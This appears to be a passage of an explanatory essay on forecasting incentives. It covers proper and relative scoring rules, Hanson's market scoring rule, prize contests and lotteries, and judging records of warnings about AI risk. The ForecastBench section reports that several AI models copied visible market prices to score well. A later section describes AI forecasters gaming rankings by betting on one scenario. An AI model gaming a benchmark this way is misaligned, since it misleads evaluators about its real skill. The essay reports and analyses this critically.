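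The third platform that Sempere and Lawsen criticised, CSET-Foretell at Georgetown University, passed to the University of Maryland and then to RAND, a US research organisation. In November 2024, RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions* still described the relative Brier score as its measure of accuracy. RAND has since closed the platform, and the archive ranks 3,433 forecasters by that score with no mention of a correction. Anyone who uses those rankings, or Good Judgment Open's, to choose a panel on AI risk should look separately at questions that closed early, because a habit of starting with high probabilities would have helped forecasters' scores most on those questions.

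Organisers can find this kind of fault with a spreadsheet before they launch a scheme. They list a few beliefs, such as 1%, 5% and 20%, and every way a question might end, including early and by cancellation. For each belief, they calculate the expected score of every possible report. If the best report ever differs from the belief, the rule rewards misreporting, and forecasters will eventually discover this.

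## Paying for information the consensus lacks

A good score doesn't show that a forecaster knew anything new. In the 100-question example, the informed dissenter had a Brier score of 0.0675 while the consensus stayed at 10% on every question. If the consensus had already matched her probabilities, anyone could have scored 0.0675 by copying it, and users of the scheme would have learned nothing from the copy. An absolute score also depends on how hard the questions are. Someone who looks up a base rate of 1% and repeats it for a hundred very unlikely harms will typically score about 0.01, far better than the dissenter.

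A *relative score* compares a forecaster with the consensus on the same questions, most simply by subtracting the consensus forecast's score from the forecaster's. With the consensus at 10%, the dissenter's relative Brier score is 0.0675 − 0.0900 = −0.0225, which is negative because she did better. Someone who copies the consensus gets 0. The alarmist, who said 60% every time, gets +0.25.

### Subtracting the consensus score

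Subtraction leaves the incentive to be honest intact. If the forecaster believes p and reports q, and the consensus is c, her expected relative Brier score is

(q − p)² − (c − p)².

The second term doesn't contain q, so she still does best by reporting q = p. She then expects to beat the consensus by (c − p)², which is 0 if she agrees with it and 0.09 if her probability is 40% and the consensus is 10%.

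This argument fails if her own report changes the benchmark. Suppose four colleagues say 10%, she believes 40%, and the organisers compare her with the average of all five forecasts. Reporting 40% raises the average from 10% to 16%, which she expects to be harder to beat because it is closer to her own estimate. She therefore expects to do best by reporting 35%. In a group of 100, the distortion shrinks from 5 percentage points to 0.3, and organisers can remove it by leaving her forecast out of the average.

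A dishonest forecaster can manipulate the crowd forecast she is scored against. Sempere and Lawsen describe someone who uses puppet accounts to make bad forecasts on the questions she has answered, so that she looks better by comparison. Organisers can check identities, or use the median forecast as the benchmark, because a few wild forecasts barely shift it.

### Paying for each change to the forecast

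The economist Robin Hanson built a market out of relative scores. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposes a *market scoring rule*, which keeps a single current forecast that anyone can change at any time. Once the outcome is known, each person receives the score of the forecast he or she made minus the score of the one it replaced. With the logarithmic score, this comes to

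payment if the event happens = ln(new forecast / old forecast)

payment if it doesn't = ln[(1 − new forecast) / (1 − old forecast)]

These are payments, so higher is better. The table starts from a consensus of 10%.

| Change | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Worth to someone who believes 40% | Worth to someone who believes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% to 40% | +1.386 | −0.405 | +0.311 | −0.226 |
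| 10% to 60% | +1.792 | −0.811 | +0.230 | −0.551 |

A forecaster who repeats the consensus earns nothing. Someone who believes the probability is 40% does best by moving the forecast to 40%, because they can't change the forecast that came before theirs. Exaggerating to 60% cuts their expected profit by about a quarter. An alarmist who moved every forecast in the 100-question example from 10% to 60% would lose 0.551 per question, since only ten of the events happened.

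Suppose the dissenter moves the forecast from 10% to 40% and someone else then moves it back to 20%. If the event happens, the dissenter gains 1.386 and the other person loses 0.693. The organisers pay the difference, 0.693, which is what a single move from 10% to 20% would have cost them. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that the organisers' bill depends only on the first and last forecasts, so a thousand participants cost no more than one. If the starting forecast of 10% is well calibrated, the organisers can expect to pay at most 0.325 per question, or $32.50 at $100 a unit, even if the participants end up certain of every answer. Moving all 100 forecasts to the informed dissenter's would cost $970.

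The organisers' money matters because people who only want to make money have little reason to bet against each other. One side wins only what the other loses, so someone's eagerness to bet against you is a sign that you will lose. Hanson considers a case in which one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows they lack that information. Prices in an ordinary market will never reflect what that person knows, because nobody will take the other side of the bet. A researcher who has noticed an unusual danger in an AI system is often in this position, but under a market scoring rule she can bet against the organisers.

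The rule pays whoever moves the forecast first, so a second person with the same evidence earns nothing. That suits warnings, which are more useful when they come early. But someone can also push the forecast the wrong way, wait for others to follow, and then profit by correcting it.

Participants must also deposit as much as they could lose, which can keep forecasts of rare, distant harms too high. At $100 a unit, an alarmist who raises a forecast from 1% to 5% loses only about $4 if nothing happens. Anyone who moves it back can earn that $4, but must deposit $161 until the question closes. If that takes five years, the same $161 in a savings account at 4% would earn $35. So the forecast may stay at 5% even when everybody else thinks it too high. The organisers can fix this by paying interest on deposits.

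*Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) describes an early field trial, DAGGRE, a market on foreign events that ran from September 2011 to May 2013 with about 300 users a month. DAGGRE paid people for taking part but not for their performance, so it didn't test whether payments for information the consensus lacks work. SciCast, the larger market on science and technology planned next, was to pay users nothing.

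### Copying, skipping and keeping quiet

Relative scoring goes wrong when organisers choose a bad benchmark or add up the results badly. Some schemes subtract the average of all forecasters' scores instead of the score of the average forecast. Sempere and Lawsen prove that, under these schemes, a forecaster who knows nothing about a question should copy the average forecast rather than leave the question blank.

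The five analysts from the first section, who gave a harm 1%, 2%, 2%, 4% and 30%, show why. Their average forecast is 7.8%. If the harm happens, their Brier scores average 0.8625, while a newcomer who copied the 7.8% gets 0.8501. If it doesn't, theirs average 0.0185 and the newcomer gets 0.0061. Either way, the newcomer beats their average score by 0.0124 without adding any information. This advantage equals the variance of the five forecasts, so it is largest where people disagree most. Scoring everyone relative to the average forecast removes it, because a copy of that forecast then earns 0.

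Other rules can also reward copying. Sempere and Lawsen looked at the points system that Metaculus used in 2021. Lawsen, who was among its top 50 forecasters, thought that someone who copied the median on every question could reach the top 100 within a few months. They also found at least one forecaster in the top ten who had been less accurate per question than the crowd. Copying makes the crowd's forecast slow to change, since copyists seldom update their numbers.

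With relative scores, the informed dissenter can improve her average by skipping the 80 quiet questions, rather than the 20 risky ones she would skip with absolute scores. She expects to beat the consensus by 0.09 on each question where she says 40%, but by only 0.0056 where she says 2.5%, so answering the quiet questions lowers her average from 0.09 to 0.0225. Sempere and Lawsen prove that anyone who wants a good average should answer only when they expect to beat the crowd by more than they usually do. A forecaster who knows that a 5% alarm is false would therefore not answer that question.

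If the organisers add up relative scores instead of averaging them, an unanswered question counts as 0 and every improvement adds to the forecaster's total. The dissenter then scores 1.8 on the risky questions and 0.45 on the quiet ones. The drawback is that people with more free time can collect more points.

Competition also gives people a reason to hide their evidence, because rivals can use it. Sempere and Lawsen report that half of the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they answered. Another top-ten forecaster admitted to commenting less once prize money was involved. After a first round with few comments, the organisers of a $50,000 tournament on AI progress began to require at least three from each participant. Metaculus later introduced a medal based on how many of a person's comments attracted many upvotes. But readers can upvote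 a comment because it is witty or agreeable, and neither the comment requirement nor the medal measures whether a comment made anyone's forecast more accurate.

A market scoring rule removes part of the problem. Once someone has moved the forecast, later changes can't reduce their payment, so they lose nothing by explaining their reasoning. In a contest for rank, explaining it helps their rivals overtake them. Organisers who use a market scoring rule could therefore pay a small bonus for reasons and publish them alongside each change.

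### Copying or skill on ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with people, sets 500 questions every two weeks, half drawn from data series such as share prices and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Entrants to its main ranking, the "tournament", see the market's forecast from about ten days before the deadline. In October 2025 Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that several AI models had copied this forecast. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then the best AI model on these questions, made forecasts that had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. A separate ranking withheld the market forecasts so that models had to work out their own answers.

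In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that a system from Cassi AI had become the first AI to overtake the median superforecaster on market questions. On the combined ranking, the difference between Cassi and the superforecasters was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

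Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, replied eight days later in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone in July 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, while AI systems had kept improving. It also said that the institute's announcement ignored the copying problem.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what a copyist would score. The benchmark's index is 100 × (1 − the square root of the adjusted Brier score), so a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always forecasts 50% gets 50. These were the results for market questions in August 2026.

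| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| The institute's own runs of AI models, without market prices | 51.5 |
| The same models, with prices | 68.1 |
| Copying the price that entrants saw | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The models in the second row would have done better by submitting the price unchanged. Of the 273 entries on the published ranking, 204 scored no better than an entry that copied the price. Dominus also tested 527 entries, including many that the ranking leaves out, and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market. After correcting for the number of tests, none was significantly better. The essay describes this as losing to the price that entrants had seen, but the test used the price on the due date, which was more recent and more accurate. The institute told Dominus that this is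 the right standard, because tournament systems have tools and can look up the latest price.

The choice of benchmark price affects how far a forecaster appears to beat the market. On 3,175 questions, the price on the due date had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older price 0.0843. If organisers used the older price as the benchmark, someone who copied the newer one would appear to beat the market by 0.0076, more than two-fifths of the superforecasters' lead of 0.0173. A scheme should therefore record the consensus at the moment each person answers.

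Two forecasters, Cassi and the median superforecaster, did beat the due-date price when Dominus tested them individually (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus considers these tests fair because other people had already singled out both. That is true of the superforecasters, who had earned the title before ForecastBench existed. But the institute singled out Cassi because it topped the same ranking, and the best of several hundred entries usually owes something to luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes a respondent to an earlier survey as saying that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Testing Cassi on questions it answered after the announcement would avoid this problem.

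A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying either. Half the market questions had prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecaster would give a similar probability. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% looked about right.

A newer comparison avoids the problem of old human forecasts. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the same Metaculus questions. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. The best AI systems are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters. But most AI entries on ForecastBench would earn nothing from a scheme that paid only for improving on the market.

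### What a person adds to a group

A forecaster who is less accurate than the consensus can still have information the consensus lacks. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did slightly worse than the prices on a set of heavily traded markets, so it would have earned nothing under a relative score. Yet the best weighted average of the system's forecasts and the prices gave the system about a third of the weight, and this combination was more accurate than either alone.

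In 2015, the psychologists David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed measuring each forecaster's *contribution*, the average difference between the group's score with that person's forecasts and its score without them. They drop people whose contribution is negative and weight the rest by their contributions. In their data, this gave better group forecasts than either a simple average or an average weighted by people's absolute scores.

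Suppose the true chance of harm in the example of the five analysts is 10%. The analyst who said 30% is then further from the truth than the group's average of 7.8%, so her expected Brier score is worse than the average's. But without her the average would fall to 2.25%, so she improves the group's forecast even though she overstates the danger. This benefit depends on how the organisers combine the forecasts. The median is 2% with or without her, so a group that uses the median gains nothing from her forecast.

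Paying people by contribution would give them a reason to misreport their beliefs. If the analyst believes 10% and knows that the other four average 2.25%, she maximises her expected payment by reporting 41%, because that brings the group's average to 10%. Organisers can use contribution to decide whom to invite back or listen to, provided forecasters don't expect to gain from it. A market scoring rule avoids the problem because she can move the group's forecast to 10% directly.

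Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) measures a forecaster's contribution by predicting outcomes from the market price alone, then adding the forecaster's probabilities and recording how much the logarithmic score improves. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, the standard AI models improved the score by about 0.001 per question. Superforecasters improved it by about 0.09, close to the informed dissenter's lead of 0.097 over the consensus in the 100-question example. The human figure is very uncertain because it comes from a single round with 23 superforecasters and 56 questions. The AI figure excludes specialised systems like Cassi, which did somewhat better.

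The same paper shows that subtracting the price's score can't change a ranking if everyone answers the same questions, because everyone loses the same amount. Relative scoring matters for deciding who has earned a payment and who has only matched the market. The contribution measure can change the order, but it was too noisy to rank individual models. When the researchers split the questions randomly into halves, rankings by Brier score agreed well (a reliability of 0.87), but rankings by contribution hardly agreed (0.09). Organisers with a few dozen questions should apply such measures only to groups.

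### Prediction markets on AI

Where a busy prediction market exists, its price is usually the best benchmark for rewarding people who beat the consensus. Hanson cites a market on US presidential elections that was closer to the result than polls taken at the same time in about three-quarters of comparisons. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million settled questions on four platforms. The study found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Informed dissenters have the most to offer in those areas.

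Beating a market price once doesn't prove much. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the market on 16 races, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. Iowa, Ohio and Michigan account for about three-quarters of that lead. In all three, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than the market did, and the Democrat won. One correct judgement about the national mood could explain most of the result, so the 16 races amount to far fewer than 16 independent tests.

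The AI prediction markets that attract the most money are seldom about harm. In 2025, for example, Polymarket ran monthly markets on which company's model would lead a public chatbot ranking. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets cover only a small set of questions of general interest and that disputes over the rules spoil many of them. A question such as whether an AI agent will cause a $1 billion loss by 2028 may attract few traders, and a price set by five people deserves no more trust than any other average of five opinions. Organisers who want a useful price on such a question will probably have to subsidise the market.

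Prices in thinly traded markets are also easier to distort. Sempere and Lawsen describe how an unknown polling firm published a 2017 poll that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of Michigan senator Debbie Stabenow. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before closing at 70. The firm denied trying to move the market. A false rumour about a dangerous AI system could move prices in the same way, so organisers should use an average price over several days as the benchmark.

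### Public bets

Two people who disagree about AI can also bet directly with each other. At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They listed ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film and making a Nobel-quality scientific discovery. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

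A bet like this commits both sides to a date, a list of criteria and a panel of judges, which most warnings and reassurances about AI lack. But the odds give only a bound on each side's estimate. Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so on money alone he should accept only if he thinks the chance of success is above 91%. Marcus should accept if he thinks it is below 91%, so his acceptance doesn't show whether he thinks success is unlikely or, say, 85% likely. The result will be crude as well, because achieving seven of the ten feats counts the same as achieving none.

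The stakes are also hard to interpret. Neither man can win money for himself, and for people who make their living partly from their opinions, the publicity may be worth more than the sum at risk. Hanson lists "bar bets", made to show off expertise, among the reasons people bet when the odds alone don't justify it.

A forecaster who dislikes risk will not move the forecast all the way to her own probability. For example, suppose she believes 40% when the consensus is 10%, and she values each doubling of her money equally. Under the market scoring rule at $100 a unit, she would move the forecast to only about 23% if she had $100 in total, and to about 36% if she had $1,000. A reader who took 23% as her belief would underestimate how worried she is. Organisers can reduce this gap by keeping stakes small compared with what participants own. In theory they can also pay in lottery tickets, since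 the score then changes only the chance of winning a fixed prize.

A long run of winning bets may only mean that someone chose their opponents well. Suppose the consensus of 10% is correct, and a commentator who knows nothing more finds people who believe 40%. She offers to bet with them as if the chance were 25%, so both sides expect to profit. She will win about nine bets out of ten and make money, but she has added no information to the consensus. To make bets useful as evidence, both sides should publish their actual probabilities and that day's consensus forecast when they agree the terms. Anyone can then score each of them relative to the consensus, whatever the stakes were.

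## Awarding prizes and rankings without inviting exaggeration

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if forecasters want the best expected score. Most contests rank people and give a prize, or a title such as "superforecaster", to those at the top, rather than paying by score. Someone who wants to finish first can often improve their chances by misreporting their beliefs.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple case in which two people forecast one event and the one with the better score takes the whole prize. The first believes the event has an 80% chance, and the second believes and reports 90%. If the first reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports anything above 90%, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Reporting 95%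 worsens her expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.18 but quadruples her chance of winning the prize.

When the harm is rare, the prize often rewards false reassurance. In the first section's example, an informed dissenter who gave a harm a 5% chance could never come first, because her rivals said 1% and 60%. If she reports 0% instead, she has a 95% chance of winning, because she wins whenever the harm doesn't occur. Reporting more than 60% would give her only a 5% chance. Exaggerating the risk becomes the better gamble when so many rivals have said 0% that splitting the prize with them would be worth less than a small chance of winning it alone.

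*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. They typically do best by reporting probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than they believe. Readers who take these numbers at face value will think well-calibrated forecasters are overconfident, but a decision maker who knows how much they exaggerate can correct for it.

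### What winners say they did

In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest to forecast an American college basketball tournament on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. According to Witkowski and colleagues, he told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five and win a prize. Predicting competitors' entries does not add to anyone's knowledge of basketball.

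Astral Codex Ten's *Who predicted 2022* (2023) reports a contest in which 508 people gave probabilities for 71 events. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, said he had tried to maximise his chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer, so he looked for outcomes that few others would predict. He thought people were underrating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, and that an invasion would also disrupt inflation and asset prices. He therefore gave higher probabilities on the linked questions than he would have given each one alone. He thought he would have done much worse than the average entrant without an invasion, but he considered last place no worse than second.

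The eighth-place finisher entered under a long pseudonym explaining that he was overconfident on purpose, because he cared only about the chance of doing very well. According to the entry form, people had nothing to gain by this. Kupyn had a real insight about Ukraine, but anyone who took his numbers as his beliefs would have overestimated how worried he was.

### How much luck decides

Gambling helps forecasters win because luck has a large influence on who comes first. Suppose every event is as uncertain as a coin flip, and a forecaster is always 10 percentage points away from the true probability. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calculates that such a forecaster has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. A perfect forecaster who faces twenty such rivals, each with independent errors, has only about a 3% chance of finishing first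 after 100 questions and just over a 60% chance after 400.

Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) reports that 5 of the 15 best forecasters of 2022 entered the next year's contest and finished, on average, at the 88th percentile of about 3,300 entrants. Scott Alexander, who ran both contests, concludes that most winners have about 90th-percentile skill and win because they are also lucky. Five volunteers are a small sample, but few organisers check how their winners do in later contests.

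Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest on five questions about quantities, such as a price on a given date, with prizes for the top three. One entrant knew the true range of possibilities for every question and faced 30 less accurate rivals. When she forecast honestly, she reached the top three 13.46% of the time, not much better than the 9.7% she would get if all 31 entrants had equal chances. Distorting her forecast on one question raised her chance to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. These figures are the best results from many noisy simulations, so they probably overstate the gain slightly.

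The gain from distorting the forecast on a single question became much smaller after about ten questions. But ten may not be enough when there are more entrants. In another simulation, with 100 entrants, 30 questions and prizes for the top five, the perfect forecaster won a prize about 10% of the time. Some less accurate entrants, whose forecasts were off-centre, won one about 15% of the time. Their scores were lower on average but more variable, which helped because finishing near the top takes an unusually good result.

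Even a very large number of questions doesn't guarantee honest forecasts. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a clear leader improves her chance of winning by moving her forecasts towards her rivals'. Suppose the leader knows that each of 32 events has a 90% chance, while her rivals know nothing and say 50%. If she says 90%, she beats them when more than 70% of the events happen, but if she says 70%, more than 60% is enough.

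In this example the leader gains very little by distorting her forecast, because she would lose less than one contest in a thousand if she were honest. But the prize gives her no reason to avoid distorting it by 20 points, and the organisers lose her information. In a contest about AI risk, an informed dissenter with a big lead would have a reason to tone down her warnings. However, Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will both report something close to what they believe if each thinks they might win but is unsure enough about the other's forecasts and the outcomes.

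### Why a fair contest needs a lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest can be strictly truthful. A contest is deterministic if the same forecasts and outcomes always produce the same winner, and strictly truthful if reporting your real belief always gives you a better chance of winning than any other report.

If there is one question and everyone else's forecasts are fixed, any probability a person reports has one of four results: she wins if the event happens, wins if it doesn't, wins either way or never wins. She could report infinitely many probabilities, so many of them must give her exactly the same chance of winning. Adding questions increases the number of possible results, but that number remains finite.

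Their alternative, the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), draws the winner at random but gives better forecasters better odds. With n forecasters, each person's chance is

chance of winning = (1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others).

The score must run from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better, so organisers can use 1 minus the Brier score. The chances always add up to 100%. Here is the earlier pair again, with the second forecaster still reporting 90%.

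| First forecaster's report | Her chance if the event happens | Her chance if it doesn't | Overall chance, if she believes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 50.4% | 45.4% | 49.4% |

A forecaster no longer gains by exaggerating. Her chance of winning rises linearly with her own score, and she can't change her rival's, so she does best by maximising her expected score. As with the lottery tickets in the previous section, it doesn't matter how much she dislikes risk.

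The drawback is that skill hardly affects who wins. In the example with 100 questions and four forecasters, ELF averages each person's chance of winning over all the questions, which would give the informed dissenter a 27.7% chance, the consensus follower 27.0%, the person who always says 0% 26.6% and the alarmist 18.6%. With n forecasters, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 people would have at most a 2% chance of winning.

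A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win, but only slowly. If the dissenter and the consensus follower compare total Brier scores, she beats him about 95% of the time over 100 questions. Under I-ELF, with the same four people, she would need about 26,000 questions to have the same chance of winning more lotteries than he does.

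Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, prove that the number of questions the I-ELF lottery needs grows slightly faster than the number of forecasters. They propose a different lottery that needs far fewer questions but lets forecasters gain by reporting forecasts slightly different from what they believe. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, knew of no significant competition that had used either lottery, and attribute this partly to organisers' dislike of randomness.

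Their own proposal has no lottery. It compares each person's forecasts with the average forecast of the most accurate other entrants, roughly the top 5%, instead of with the outcomes, which removes much of the luck. In data from two past tournaments, the new score predicted people's performance on other questions better than the usual score did. But old data can't show whether people would be more honest under the new rule. The rule is also badly suited to rewarding warnings. If the best entrants say 10% and an informed dissenter says 40% because of something only she knows, she loses 0.09 on that question even if she is right.

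### When one event settles many questions

I-ELF is strictly truthful only if forecasters believe the questions are independent. That is doubtful for AI, where a single breakthrough could settle dozens of questions at once. Witkowski and colleagues note that if every question is a copy of the first, no contest can reliably find the best forecaster.

Suppose a contest asks about 100 possible harms from AI agents in one year. There is a 10% chance of a breakthrough that makes agents far more capable. Each harm has a 60% chance of happening with the breakthrough and a 2% chance without it. An honest forecaster gives every harm 7.8%, the average of the two cases weighted by their probabilities. Her two rivals each assume they know whether the breakthrough will come.

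| Forecast for every harm | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Chance of the best score | Chance under ELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (assumes no breakthrough) | 0.075 | 85% | 37.8% |
| 7.8% (honest) | 0.072 | 5% | 37.9% |
| 60% (assumes a breakthrough) | 0.344 | 10% | 24.3% |

The honest forecaster has the best expected score but the smallest chance of the top score. Adding questions about the same year would lower that chance further, because it would reduce the luck that occasionally lets her win. ELF still rewards honest forecasts when questions are linked, but it barely distinguishes her from the rival who assumes no breakthrough. I-ELF would need so many questions to tell them apart that whoever guessed right about the breakthrough would usually win.

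*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that benchmarks for AI forecasters can reward the same gamble. If a system is forecasting the politics of 2025 from before the 2024 US presidential election, its best way to top a ranking may be to assume that one candidate will win and base every other forecast on that. When developers enter many models with different biases, one of them will probably have bet on the right scenario, and the ranking will overrate it. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models behave this way, since the models' forecasts are often inconsistent with each other. But a developer who keeps whichever version scores best could unintentionally select for this behavior.

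One recommendation is to test forecasters over several separate periods, with different starting dates, so that no single event decides the ranking. This works well when the event is as uncertain as an election, but less well for rare breakthroughs. If each period has a 10% chance of a breakthrough, there is a 59% chance that five periods pass without one, and a forecaster who always assumed there would be none will then probably still be ahead.

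Conditional questions, like the earlier pair of forecasts with and without a safety law, help more. The organisers ask for the probability of the breakthrough and for two forecasts of each harm, one if the breakthrough happens and one if it doesn't, then void the forecasts for the case that didn't occur. If no breakthrough comes, the honest forecaster and her rival are both scored on 2% for each harm, and she falls behind only on the question about the breakthrough. Her expected deficit in total Brier score over the contest shrinks from 0.34 to 0.01, which ordinary differences in skill can easily outweigh.

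### Comparing the prize structures

Organisers have good reasons to want one big prize. Witkowski and colleagues note that the forecasting contest run by the film-rental company Netflix would probably have attracted less attention without its million-dollar prize, and that one payment costs less to administer than hundreds. Other ways of awarding prizes attract different people and have different weaknesses.

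| Structure | Whom it attracts | What it costs | How gaming would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize for the top score | Gamblers and people who want publicity | Little to run, but makes forecasts less honest | Forecasts near 0% or 100%, and winners who fall back the next year |
| Payment by score | Careful people who are content with modest sums | Many small payments and little publicity | High early forecasts on questions that may settle early |
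| Top score over many questions | People with spare time, and AI systems | Writing and settling the questions | The same bet repeated across linked questions |
| Lottery | People who don't mind losing to luck | Good forecasters often win nothing | One person entering under several names |
| Wide prize bands | Professionals who want a credential | Smaller prizes or a larger budget | Scores bunched just above the cut-off |
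| Team prizes | People who already work together | Some members do little work | Members who copy one colleague |

Payment by score comes closest to what the theory of scoring rules assumes. Organisers who need a fixed budget can use the formula that ELF borrows from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004). Each person receives their own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments cancel out, and the organisers can add an equal fee for everyone. In effect, each person's share of the pot equals their chance of winning under ELF. With $10,000 and the four forecasters above, the dissenter would earn $2,773, the consensus follower $2,698 and the alarmist $1,865. The consensus follower would therefore earn a lot for adding nothing. The market scoring rule from the previous section suits a scheme for warnings better because it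 pays the consensus follower nothing.

Payment dates can also encourage exaggeration. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that even a strictly proper rule gives people who prefer money sooner a reason to misreport if one outcome brings earlier payment, as when a disaster settles a question before its deadline. Suppose a harm could occur only in the next few weeks but the question closes in five years, and a forecaster values money paid then at half its face value. If she believes the harm has a 10% chance of occurring, she does best under the Brier score by reporting 18%. Organisers can prevent this by paying everyone on the same date, whatever happens.

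Giving a certificate to everyone in the top quarter, or rewarding some other wide band, leaves most people some distance from the cut-off, but those just below it still have a reason to gamble and those just above it to copy their rivals. This temptation is strongest late in a contest, once people know where they stand. Organisers can remove it by collecting every forecast before the first event and keeping the forecasts private until then. But nobody can then update a warning when new evidence arrives, so a scheme meant to give early warning may need a fresh round of questions every few months.

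Team prizes can reduce forecasters' incentive to hide evidence from rivals. Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying a chosen group of forecasters in proportion to the accuracy of its forecasts, so that members gain by sharing what they know. Lichtendahl and Winkler devise joint scoring rules with the same aim and prove that the rules are strictly proper. A team can still outvote an informed dissenter, especially if it submits the median of its members' forecasts, so organisers should let members record their own probabilities alongside the team's.

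Any of these schemes can fail if the organisers also publish a ranking. Sempere and Lawsen note that when being known as the best forecaster is worth more than the prize, people will exaggerate to reach the top even if a lottery awards the money. They suggest keeping winners anonymous, but then an informed dissenter wouldn't earn the reputation that makes people listen to her next warning. Publishing a broad grade, together with the full list of a person's forecasts and the consensus at the time, gives her a reputation without making it worthwhile to exaggerate to come first.

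## Judging a public record of past warnings

Most people who warn about AI have never entered a forecasting contest. Anyone deciding whether to trust their next warning has to go by what they have said in books, posts and interviews, and admirers and critics can each pick the examples that suit them. Someone who makes forty guesses, each with an even chance of coming true, will get about twenty right, which gives admirers and critics about twenty examples each.

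A fair assessment takes five steps:

1. Collect every forecast the person made in a fixed period and a fixed set of places, such as one blog and all interviews since 2023. Include reassurances, and publish a count of the statements that are too vague to score.
2. Write the grading rules before looking up any outcomes. They should say what words like "likely" mean, whether a half-right prediction earns anything, and who rules on unclear cases.
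3. Score a baseline on the same questions. The consensus forecast on the day the person spoke is best, and a base rate or the recent trend will do if nobody recorded one.
4. Estimate how many independent questions the record contains, which is usually far fewer than the number of predictions.
5. Publish the uncertainty with the score.

Old forecasts often use words instead of numbers. A grader might decide beforehand that "likely" means anything from 55% to 85%, and then score the forecasts at both ends of the range. If the person looks skilled at one end and unskilled at the other, the record isn't enough to tell whether they are skilled.

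### The forecaster's dilemma

The public usually takes an interest in forecasters after a disaster, when it looks for whoever predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows how badly this can mislead. The paper simulated 10,000 outcomes of a quantity with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which could represent how far a year's losses are above or below normal. A third of the variation was foreseeable and the rest was chance. One forecaster knew everything foreseeable. Another always forecast the average. The third, called the extremist, always added 2.5 to the best possible forecast.

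| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows everything foreseeable | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always forecasts the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's error is ten times as large as the best forecaster's overall, but it is the smallest of the three forecasters' errors on extreme outcomes. Extreme outcomes happen mostly because chance pushes an ordinary year upwards, which nobody can foresee. In years when the outcome is 2, the best forecaster has said 0.67 on average, which is 1.33 too low, and the extremist has said 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. Nobody checks the forecasts for ordinary years, when the extremist is 2.5 too high on average.

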